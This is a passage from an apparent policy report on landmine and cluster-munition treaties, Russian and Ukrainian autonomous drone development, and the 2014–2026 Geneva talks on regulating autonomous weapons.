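The ministers said they wanted flexibility and freedom of choice. They may have learned from Ukraine, where small groups of soldiers now make many of the attacks on foot. They may also have wanted to show Moscow and their own voters that they were serious, which does not mean they were bluffing. Finland is seeking a million mines, according to *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026), which was written for a group that opposes the plan. *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Poland and Finland together intend to make millions.

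The treaty's exit clause probably made them hurry. A member can leave on six months' notice, but, as under the CCW, a member at war when the notice period ends stays bound until the war is over. Drafters included this rule to stop governments from dropping the ban when they most wanted to, but it also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

Ukraine had missed that chance. On 18 July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the end of the war, although the treaty has no provision for this. According to the draft law behind the decision, Ukraine had joined relying on the security assurances of 1994, in which Russia promised not to use force against it, so the invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances. Landmine Monitor replies that Ukraine knowingly joined a treaty meant for wartime, whoever starts the war. The reply is the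 stronger legal argument, but few governments would accept being told to obey a ban that their invader never joined.

Ukraine's experience also shows how vulnerable the treaty left a member. Ukraine destroyed its POM-2 mines in 2018, four years after Russia first attacked it, and Russian forces now scatter the same type on its territory. But Ukraine had missed its deadline for destroying its stockpile and still reported almost 3.4 million anti-personnel mines. Its workshops have also been making more mines for drones to drop, some with 3D printers. Landmine Monitor described growing signs of Ukrainian use in 2025, and its 2026 edition, according to ABC News, found that Ukraine had been using mines too. The treaty deprived Ukraine of some useful weapons, but evidence that Ukraine lost much ground as a result is hard to find.

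So the treaty restrained the United States somewhat and Russia hardly at all, and it left Russia's neighbours slightly exposed. They could accept that because other weapons do most of what an anti-personnel mine does. Autonomous drones would be much harder to do without.

### Cluster munitions

Governments did the same with cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. After CCW members failed to agree on a ban in 2006, Norway led separate talks that produced a treaty in 2008. More than a hundred countries have joined it, but the United States, Russia, China and Ukraine have not.

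The results look similar for cluster munitions. The last American manufacturer stopped producing them in 2016, complaining that the political climate made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. But Russia and Ukraine have both used them since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty banning them.

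In 2011 the United States pressed at the CCW for a protocol weaker than the 2008 treaty, one that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Russia and China were among the states prepared to negotiate it. American officials pointed out that countries outside the 2008 treaty held most of the world's stocks. About fifty governments, many of them members of that treaty, objected that the protocol would make newer cluster munitions respectable, and the talks collapsed.

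They had a point, since Russia's conduct under the mine protocol suggests it might not have kept this one either. But the old weapons leave the most unexploded bombs behind, and a protocol would have obliged the three powers to get rid of at least some of those weapons. Instead, those powers have no treaty limit specifically on cluster munitions. Egypt and Iran still complain that the Ottawa treaty was negotiated outside the UN, though some of the states that stay out would probably have found another reason if it had been negotiated inside. Governments that want to move the talks on autonomous weapons to another forum will have to decide whether to also accept a weaker rule in Geneva.

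## What Russia would give up in its war against Ukraine

Russia has ignored even mild rules on mines because mines help it hold a long front, and its army depends far more on drones. Colonel Sergei Ishtuganov, deputy commander of Russia's new Unmanned Systems Forces, has said that drones carry out up to 80 per cent of Russian fire missions and hit about 300 targets a day, according to *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Volodymyr Zelensky attributed 96 per cent of Russia's losses in March 2026 to drones, Euromaidan Press' *Russian recruit reaches the front. Thirty minutes later, the drones find him* reports. Both men had reason to exaggerate, but they agree that drones are the most important weapon in the war.

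People still fly most of these drones. How much Russia would lose from a limit on autonomous weapons therefore depends on how much of the work it has already handed to software and how much more it hopes to hand over.

### Why both armies want machine guidance

A typical small attack drone sends video to a pilot, who steers it into the target by radio. Jammers near the target can drown out the signal, and hills and buildings block it as the drone descends, so pilots often lose control just before impact. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted drones failed to reach their targets. Replacing the radio link with a fibre-optic cable prevents jamming, but the spool is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive and cannot fly as long.

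Software offers two ways round the problem. In the simpler one, the pilot chooses a target and locks on, and a small computer keeps the drone pointed at it even if the radio link fails. In the other, the drone needs no link. It navigates by comparing the ground with stored images, looks for the kinds of object it has learned to recognise, and attacks one. Only the second drone is an autonomous weapon, because it chooses its own target. Navigating by images is not enough to make it one. The Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, points out that American Tomahawk missiles were already doing that in the 1980s.

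A shortage of soldiers also makes autonomy attractive. In September 2026 Putin raised the authorised size of the armed forces by about 15,500, the fourth increase that year (Farrell, 2026, *Putin signs latest decree increasing Russian military staff*). Raising that limit does not train drone crews, and a piloted drone occupies its crew for the whole flight.

Autonomy could let each crew hit more targets, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a crew flies two drones an hour and 30 per cent of them hit, which gives 0.6 hits an hour. If having the pilot lock each drone onto a target raises the hit rate to 60 per cent, the crew gets 1.2. If the crew can instead launch twelve drones an hour that find their own targets, it gets 3.6, even if only 30 per cent hit. An army with many cheap drones and few good pilots would accept half the hit rate in exchange for three times as many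 hits per crew.

### What Russia has fielded

Russian announcements are a poor guide to what the army uses. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology at the American research organisation CNA, notes in *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* that it is often hard to tell whether the defence ministry has used AI-enabled weapons, including in Ukraine. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War was still sceptical about AI in both armies (Stepanenko 2025, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*).

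More evidence has appeared since. The fullest public account is Kateryna Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (CSIS, April 2026). Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that covers the most recent attacks.

| System | What the software reportedly does | Who picks the target | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet | Refines the final approach when the operator switches it on | Operator | About 400 launches in September 2025 |
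| Molniya-2 | Follows a target after the operator locks on | Operator | About 2,200 launches in September 2025 |
| V2U | Navigates without GPS, then searches and attacks | Apparently the software | In combat since 2025, numbers unknown |
| Molniya with an Nvidia computer and no antenna | Flies to a set place and looks for one kind of object | Apparently the software | Tests in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026 |
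| Grom and its swarm | Shares out tasks among up to ten drones | Operator | Announced in 2021, never confirmed in combat |

The Molniya is a crude aircraft of foam and plywood that volunteers first built in garages. Early versions reportedly cost about $300, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet. The state paid for mass production only after the design had worked at the front. Kronshtadt, which promised the Grom swarm, relied on government contracts and impressive exhibitions. By August 2025, industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy.

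CSIS judges that the V2U drone is probably fully autonomous. Ukrainian technicians found mobile-phone modems in the V2Us they examined in June and July 2025, but none in those from October and November. The later drones carried image-recognition software and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots. Groups of six or seven seem to keep formation by recognising coloured markings on one another's wings, though this is inferred from photographs and the drones' behaviour.

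The most alarming report about the V2U is less certain. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. Bondar treats this as autonomous behavior. But the V2Us Ukraine recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved.

The evidence for the strike of 6 July 2026 is better. A Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. It was flying with about five others, none of which transmitted radio signals. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent it to the station, where its software was meant to pick out the propane tanks. It failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching them.

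The missing antennas show that nobody was steering the drones, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. The code is stronger evidence that the software chose a target, because Ukrainian experts say it listed the kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack. Those experts work for a government that wants to show Russia as reckless and to tighten controls on chips. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the New York Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed people.

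So a small number of Russian drones probably select their own targets. People still select the targets for the drones Russia uses on a large scale, and software helps only with the last part of the attack. People also make the larger decisions. Russian military writers want AI to forecast how a battle will go and recommend a course of action, leaving the choice to the commander. Even such AI is some way off, since CSIS reports that the Russian military considers its image recognition fairly mature but its text analysis experimental. A widely used program called Glaz/Groza turns a drone operator's click into firing instructions for artillery within minutes, but an officer passes the instructions to the gun crew.

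### An army organised around drones

In August 2024 the defence ministry set up Rubicon, a centre that fights at the front and trains other drone units. Russia established the Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch in November 2025. Putin put General Denis Lyamin in charge of them on 5 August 2026, according to the Russian magazine Profile. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026), a Ukrainian account that relies on a Polish reserve colonel's analysis, lists eight brigades with a known chain of command and four whose chain of command is unknown. The branch may have its own academy by 2027.

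Putin said in April 2025 that Russia's armed forces had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. Neither figure shows how many of the drones had AI on board. A draft Russian strategy sets a target of 130,000 drones a year by 2030, but these are larger aircraft, mostly for civilian use. The factories could also supply the army.

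Since mid-2025 the ministry has also been building a database of drone footage, with each video linked to its pilot's personal number. Instructors use it to check pilots' progress, and developers use it to train AI for drones that may not need pilots.

A draft law on AI that the Russian government put out for discussion in March 2026 exempts defence and security, so it would not restrict military AI. The minister of defence and the head of the FSB, the security service, sit on the presidential commission for AI that Putin created a month earlier. Agreeing to limit autonomous drones would go against the interests of a new branch of the armed forces, its suppliers and two of the most powerful officials in Moscow.

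But these efforts have not won the war. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) reports that Ukraine usually innovates first, and Russia copies what works and produces it in quantity. It also reports that Russia's progress in 2025 brought no decisive breakthrough. In early 2025, Russian military scholars estimated that their army was one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones.

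### Far behind in the largest models

The opinion article *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) argues that Russia lags in frontier models but is becoming a leader in narrow military uses of AI. This is possible because a drone needs very little computing power, and the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer, costs a few hundred dollars.

Under its national AI strategy, Russia aims to increase its computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. If the target refers to the 16-bit calculations common in AI, about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, would be enough. If it refers to the 64-bit calculations that scientists use, Russia would need about 15,000. American companies have put more than 100,000 such chips in a single data centre.

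Skilled people are also scarce. In December 2022 Russia's digital minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left the country that year. The strategy calls for 15,500 new AI graduates a year by 2030, five times as many as in 2022, but some of them may leave too.

Russian developers make up for this by adapting models that foreign companies let anyone download, including Meta's Llama, France's Mistral and China's Qwen and DeepSeek. The hardware is foreign as well. CSIS examined 705 AI-related parts that Ukrainian military intelligence had catalogued from Russian drones.

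| Part | Made by American companies |
|---|---|
| Memory | 69% |
| Processors | 57% |
| Sensors | 38% |

Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of the 705 parts, but Ukrainian authorities say about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. The Insider reports that an Nvidia Jetson module found in a new Russian cruise missile dated from March 2025, long after the West had restricted such exports. Nvidia says it does not sell the module in Russia and cannot track resales. Servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia and other advanced chips also reached Russia through India.

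Sanctions have evidently not stopped Russia from getting computers for drones. They probably do more to hold back its large AI models, because smuggling a few thousand cheap modules is much easier than smuggling, powering and repairing the equipment for a data centre. China could make it harder for Russia to get either kind of hardware, and it has shown more interest than Russia in limiting fully autonomous weapons. So far, though, China has mostly helped Russia get round the sanctions.

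### The case for refusing and the precedent in space

These facts suggest both that Russia will refuse limits on military AI and that it will want them. Russia is fighting with drones, jamming makes autonomy more useful every year, and the next improvement may need only software and a cheap computer, so it has reason to refuse any limit on autonomous weapons. But like any state that is behind, Russia also has a motive to restrain the leader, since its rivals may soon use large models to plan campaigns, find submarines or break into networks.

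Russia does not object to arms treaties on principle, even on weapons that nobody has deployed. In 1981 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against weapons in orbit. Russia and China proposed another in 2008 and revised it in 2014, largely because they feared that the United States would put missile interceptors in space.

But Russia's drafts protected its own weapons. They would have banned weapons in orbit, but not the building or testing of ground-based missiles that can hit satellites, which suited both Russia and China. They also didn't provide for verification. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. In April 2024 it vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, two months after Washington accused it of developing such a weapon. Russia argued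 that the resolution should cover all weapons in space.

A Russian proposal on AI along the same lines would restrict the very large models and data centres that the United States has, but not cheap drones. Washington would have good reason to refuse it, much as it refused the drafts on space. The precedent therefore makes it more likely that Russia would negotiate about some kinds of military AI, but not that it would accept the limits now being discussed in Geneva.

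### Which limits would cost most

The costs below are rough judgments based on what Russia seems to be using in late 2026.

| Limit | What it would affect | Cost to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| No onboard guidance, even after a person has chosen the target | All mass-produced Molniyas, and Lancets | Very high, at once |
| No weapon that chooses its own target | The V2U and the Molniyas under test | Moderate now, high if the tests succeed |
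| No autonomous attacks on people | Drones that recognise human activity | Moderate, since drones could still hunt vehicles |
| A cap on training the largest models | Few Russian projects | Low during the war, uncertain later |
| A human decision before any nuclear launch | No known Russian weapon | Close to nothing |

The first limit would have affected about 2,600 launches in September 2025 and the second probably far fewer, so the effect on Russia depends heavily on how diplomats define "choosing a target." Russia could accept a ban on autonomous target selection today and keep nearly all of its drones. But it would give up a possible increase from 1.2 hits an hour to 3.6, which its generals may value more than anything they have now.

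*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would not cover the drone that was looking for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, although it killed three people. But soldiers on foot now make many of the attacks in Ukraine, so an army that accepted the ban would lose one of the most useful roles for autonomous drones, attacking infantry.

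A cap on the largest models would hurt Russia less than it would hurt the United States or China. Russia could keep the foreign models it has already downloaded, but it would wait longer for better ones if the cap slowed their developers. Russia would give up little under the nuclear rule, because its generals have no obvious wish to hand over the decision to launch. By most accounts, even Perimeter, the Soviet-built system for retaliating if the leadership is dead, leaves the last step to officers in a bunker.

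### What Ukraine would give up

Ukraine has said it is willing to discuss a protocol on autonomous weapons, which Russia has resisted, but the Ukrainian army is also developing such weapons. According to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, it has been testing AI in occupied Crimea that selects targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, treats the question as a matter of balancing ethics against survival.

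Ukraine may need autonomy more than Russia does. Russia has several times as many people to draw on, and Ukraine is often first with new drone software. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has called Ukraine's mastery of emerging technologies "such a great equalizer". If both countries gave up autonomous targeting and kept their word, Russia's larger army might give it the advantage, which would make Ukraine's stated openness to limits more surprising than Russia's position.

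Such a bargain is less attractive to Moscow than this suggests, for two reasons. Piloted drones cause most of the losses today, and a ban on autonomous target selection would not cover them. Either army could also cheat by loading different software onto the same aircraft. Ukraine risks little by offering to talk while it expects Russia to refuse. Its willingness is useful, but it has not yet had to choose between joining a protocol and keeping a weapon that works.

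### What a ceasefire would change

Even a quick agreement in Geneva would probably take effect too late to affect much of this war. The CCW's protocols on blinding lasers and on mines each took more than two and a half years to enter into force after negotiators adopted them. Russia would therefore be giving up the use of these weapons in a later war, or in this one if it drags on.

The CCW's exit rule gives Russia a better reason to stay out while the fighting lasts. If Russia accepted a protocol now and found after it took effect that Ukraine was cheating, Russia could not lawfully leave until the war ended. If it joined after a ceasefire, it could still have time to withdraw.

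A ceasefire might lower the benefit Russia would need from membership. In the landmine calculation, joining is worthwhile if h ≥ wm, where h is the value of membership, w is the chance of war, and m is the loss from fighting without the weapon. Russia is already at war, so w is 1. If m were 5, membership would have to be worth at least 5. If a ceasefire persuaded Moscow that the chance of more fighting was only one in five, membership would have to be worth at least 1.

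But a shaky ceasefire might leave w close to 1, and both armies would use the pause to rearm. The Unmanned Systems Forces would keep their brigades, and engineers would have time to finish software they now test on petrol stations. A limit would have the best chance after Moscow stopped expecting to fight again soon but before autonomous drones became standard equipment, and there may be no such moment.

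## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2014–2026

Diplomats in Geneva had to continue their talks without waiting for a ceasefire in Ukraine. By the autumn of 2026, they had been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than twelve years, and most of its 128 parties wanted to start negotiating a treaty. The CCW review conference ended on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate" an "instrument", which may not be legally binding.

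### The first ten years

The parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any party can send a delegation to the group, which works by consensus and can only make recommendations. It did not hold its first planned session, in August 2017, because some governments had not paid their dues.

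The group completed eleven guiding principles in 2019. In them it reaffirmed the law of war and added that people stay responsible for using autonomous weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Governments could accept this without changing what they did. By the December 2021 review conference, a majority wanted a treaty, but the parties could not agree to open negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed the major military powers.

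Russia also slowed the talks through procedure. In March 2022, soon after it invaded Ukraine, it refused to approve the group's agenda, so the experts met informally. In November 2023 it objected to observers at the CCW's annual meeting. The whole meeting was informal, and delegates negotiated its outcome behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. Russia raised the subject of observers again a year later. They include campaigners, the Red Cross and countries that have not joined the convention. Without them, fewer people can tell reporters which delegation is delaying the talks, and the argument over admitting them takes time away from discussing weapons.

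The 2023 meeting still gave the group a new mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument (reproduced in United Nations, 2025). Reaching Critical Will called this another weak mandate, but Norway later argued that governments which ask for the elements of an instrument have already accepted that an instrument should follow.

### The experts' text

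The group met for thirty days between 2024 and 2026 under Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador. He gave delegates a single "rolling text", which he revised as they argued. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, and a week later more than twenty governments commented on it at a preparatory meeting. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is the best public record of what each government wanted.

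Delegates had failed for a decade to agree on what an autonomous weapon is. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), a draft from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, described them as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counted if an operator had set the target's parameters beforehand.

On the last day, Robert in den Bosch read out his understanding of the final wording in a session that the United Nations transcribed. He understood it to cover weapons based on what they can do, whatever their designers intended. The group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. Under those proposals, an army could have argued that its drone was not covered because the self-targeting mode was only a backup.

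The chair also said that a weapon is autonomous if soldiers give it a class of objects and it decides which of them to attack, but not if they choose the targets themselves by sending it against a particular formation. On this reading, a Russian drone that follows a vehicle after its pilot has locked on would fall outside the definition, and the one sent to look for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia would fall inside it. Ireland and Colombia said later talks should build on the chair's interpretation too, but it is not part of the agreed definition.

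The text has two tiers. The first prohibits weapons that have no lawful use, such as those whose effects cannot be confined to military targets. The second permits other autonomous weapons but regulates them. This structure let governments that wanted a ban and governments that wanted guidance work on the same text, and most of the arguments were about how much belonged in each tier.

Earlier drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" means that the right amount of supervision depends on the situation. A crew that properly sets up a ship's gun to shoot down incoming missiles on the open sea may have done enough, because the gun has only seconds to react and few civilians are nearby. A drone that spends an hour looking for targets over a town needs much closer supervision. The pairing of "judgement" and "control" reflects a long disagreement.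 The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander could exercise once, before launch. Many other governments prefer "control", because it suggests that somebody can still step in. The final report uses both, "control and human judgment", and Italy noted that people may exercise them directly or indirectly.

### What the group took out

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was fairly happy with the draft that went into the last session, writing in its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the draft captured much of the substance of the discussions. After the session, the ICRC called the report a "missed opportunity".

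| Missing from or weaker in the final report | Who complained |
|---|---|
| Weapons must be reliable and predictable, and their decisions traceable | Brazil, Cuba, Ireland, Norway |
| A person must authorise material changes to the mission or targets | Norway |
| Lawyers must review a weapon again after it is modified | Ireland |
| Ethical considerations | Cuba, Ireland, Panama |
| A clear ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit | Brazil, Red Cross |

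Most of these points are practical. A commander who must predict what a drone will do needs test results before using it, and a traceable drone has to keep a record of why it attacked. With the requirements gone, the report mostly restates general law. The Red Cross complained that the report does not give developers and soldiers the specific guidance they need.

Austria blamed, but did not name, "a few delegations" for fundamental last-minute changes. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, blames those two governments for weakening the report. He reports from Geneva and openly favours a treaty, but both delegations' statements at the time support part of his account. The United States told the preparatory meeting that the group had needed more time on reviews of modified weapons, one of the subjects that had been dropped.

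Some governments also accepted the text on conditions that required little change from them. Türkiye put on record that each "must" in the text reflects only duties a state already has, that control does not mean constant direct control, and that nobody should have to share source code or training data. It also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. Consensus on such a text is weaker than it looks because the governments did not agree on what it would require.

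### The votes in New York

Russia has no veto in the General Assembly, which began voting on autonomous weapons in 2023, but the Assembly's resolutions are not binding. The figures here are from its First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes a few weeks before the full Assembly.

| | For | Against | Abstained | Russia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Against | For | Abstained |
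| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Against | For | For |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| October 2026 | 163 | – | – | – | – | – |

The 2026 total comes from Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The resolutions were modest. The first mainly requested a report from the Secretary-General, the second set up two days of consultations in New York, and the third urged the experts to finish their elements with a view to future negotiations. Russia voted against even the request for a report, which suggests it objected to any discussion outside the CCW as well as to new law.

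The United States changed sides after Donald Trump returned to office. Its 2025 vote against the resolution is good evidence of its own view, because the resolution was going to pass anyway and nobody had asked the United States to block it.

China's position has been the hardest of the three to classify. It has supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons since 2018, but it defined them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they start. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would not restrict China's own drones. At the preparatory meeting, China said briefly that it supported developing new rules and hoped for a mandate everyone could accept.

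### The case against new law

At the same meeting, Russia said that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing arguments for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". It accepted that human control matters, but said each state should decide what form the control takes. It also claimed that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce the harm of war. Russia took a similar position in May 2023, when a Russian diplomat quoted in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* said that many delegations put human control first, but that Russia's priorities "are somewhat different".

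The United States and Israel also argue that existing law is enough, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. The United States wants governments to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and to share voluntarily how they implement those rules. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, it argued that autonomy could protect civilians, for example by making weapons more accurate or letting them self-destruct if they miss. Israel has made similar arguments, and in September it stressed that the experts' report did not prejudge what kind of agreement would follow.

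The claim about accuracy has some merit. A piloted drone that loses its radio link in the last seconds may hit whatever is in front of it, and software that keeps it on the chosen target could save a bystander. But the proposed rules would not restrict guidance after a person has chosen the target. The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia apparently selected its own target. One failed attack does not prove that such weapons are worse than piloted ones, though Russia has published nothing to show that they are better.

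Supporters of a treaty reply that general rules leave too much open. The law of war requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to take precautions, but it does not specify how predictable software has to be, how long a drone may search or how large an area it may cover. Austria warned that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. The CCW's history also supports their case. The general law protecting civilians already covered mines in 1996, yet Russia accepted a protocol that set a time limit for scattered mines to self-destruct.

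Russia's word "preventive" was also out of date, because by September 2026 Russia was apparently testing autonomous weapons on a Ukrainian city. It had argued for years that it was too early to restrict weapons that nobody had built, which can be a reasonable position. Brazil's delegate told the November conference that autonomous weapons were "not weapons of the future".

Singapore raised a better objection, saying that it shared the hope for binding rules but that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable autonomous weapons stayed out. This argument concerns timing and membership, so people who think existing law is inadequate can accept it.

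### Before the conference

The most ambitious proposal came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 14 October 2026). On 22 October an Irish-led group of fifty states called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting.

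The next day Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who would chair the committee on new weapons, proposed a slower version, with fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end. The total of thirty days matched the time the experts had just spent on the elements. The United States reportedly suggested taking five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that governments can negotiate a treaty in fifteen months, which is about how long the bans on landmines and cluster munitions took.

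### Five days and a night

The conference opened on Monday 16 November with another dispute over observers' rights. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia was holding up the proceedings. Løvold reported that Russia had blocked the agenda and that the talks went off camera. The dispute also hurt governments unconnected to the campaigners. On the last day, delegates from Egypt, which attends as an observer because it never ratified the convention, shouted at the chair because the parties had shut several non-members out of the negotiations.

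By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 governments in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal, but the consensus rule let any state block it, so the majority had more to concede.

By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of Schialer's proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording that someone has not accepted. Løvold's account of what followed is the most detailed available.

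| Time | Wording on offer |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
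| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Delegates did not seem to know what a "framework protocol" was, given that the CCW is itself a framework. They also disagreed about content. Under the draft as it stood by Thursday, the future agreement would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". That wording would have given the United States most of what it wanted before anyone had written a rule.

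Negotiators were already considering a non-binding deal on Friday evening, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), another Reuters report. By two in the morning the text no longer included a promise of a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The majority gave up both terms, and the conference adopted the resulting text shortly before five.

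### What the parties agreed to do

The experts are now to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have until 2028 to work on it, and the parties left it to them to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a report from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Both that recommendation and any later decision by the parties to adopt a protocol will need consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block either one.

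Bot Mutiny wrote that the talks had collapsed, while *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP story in The New Indian Express, presented the outcome as an opening for a pact. The earlier mandates help show which account is more accurate.

| Decided in | What the experts were to do |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "Elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
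| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The 2026 wording uses the same verb as the 2021 wording, as United Nations (2022) shows, but the object of that verb has changed from measures to elements to a whole instrument. The talks have made real but very slow progress.

The loss of "negotiate" may matter less than it seemed at the time. In 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. Russia sponsored that resolution, so it knows that a mandate without the word "negotiate" can lead to a treaty. The vague word "instrument" doesn't rule out a treaty either. In 2002 the CCW's parties told their experts to negotiate an instrument on unexploded munitions, without settling its legal status, and a year later they adopted it as Protocol V.

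No great power held out against Protocol V, which deals mainly with cleaning up after a war and so restricts an army little while it is fighting. In 2026 the absence of the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate was probably the bigger loss. A text with neither would be a declaration, whatever its title, and any delegation can now say that the mandate does not call for them.

### Who blocked what

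Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Løvold names the United States as well. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), again summarising the Guardian, reports that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate filibustering but said the Americans had sought a statement everyone could accept.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. At the preparatory meeting, the American delegate asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more sessions and technical subgroups, and spoke of what experts would need "to develop an instrument". A government that wanted no result would probably not have planned the work in such detail. But the Reuters report and the 2025 vote suggest that Washington wanted a result without legal force. It probably helped weaken the instrument's proposed content and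 was then willing to agree to talks about it. Løvold blames both governments in his headline, but in his account of the last hours, only the Russian delegation refuses specific words.

The positions of Britain, France and Germany are also in dispute. At the end of the conference, the Guardian reported that all three were resisting a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. Two weeks earlier, it had listed France and Germany among the fifty states asking for a strict mandate to negotiate, and noted that Britain had not joined them. The table combines the September transcript with these later reports.

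| Government | What it wanted next | View of binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | A group that stays "a forum for discussions" | Sees no need for them |
| United States | A long mandate with technical subgroups | Opposed |
| Israel | More "constructive discussion" | Existing law is enough |
| India | Time for more deliberation | Wary of slowing technology down |
| Türkiye | Talks within the CCW | Opposed to any step towards them |
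| China | A mandate that all can accept | Open to a protocol |
| Britain | A mandate with "broad support" | Did not join the fifty |
| Germany | More work on "a meaningful instrument" | Joined the fifty |
| France | Possibly a mandate to negotiate | Joined the fifty |

France told the preparatory meeting that the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that France would work towards whatever could win consensus. Germany's statement did not use the word "negotiate". Both had helped write a paper on the options, one of which, according to Brazil, was to keep talking. So they supported negotiations without insisting that these produce a treaty. A government with that position can sign the Irish-led call in October and seek a political declaration in November, and a reporter could fairly describe it as supporting either. Britain's position was more consistent, and closer to that of the United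 States.

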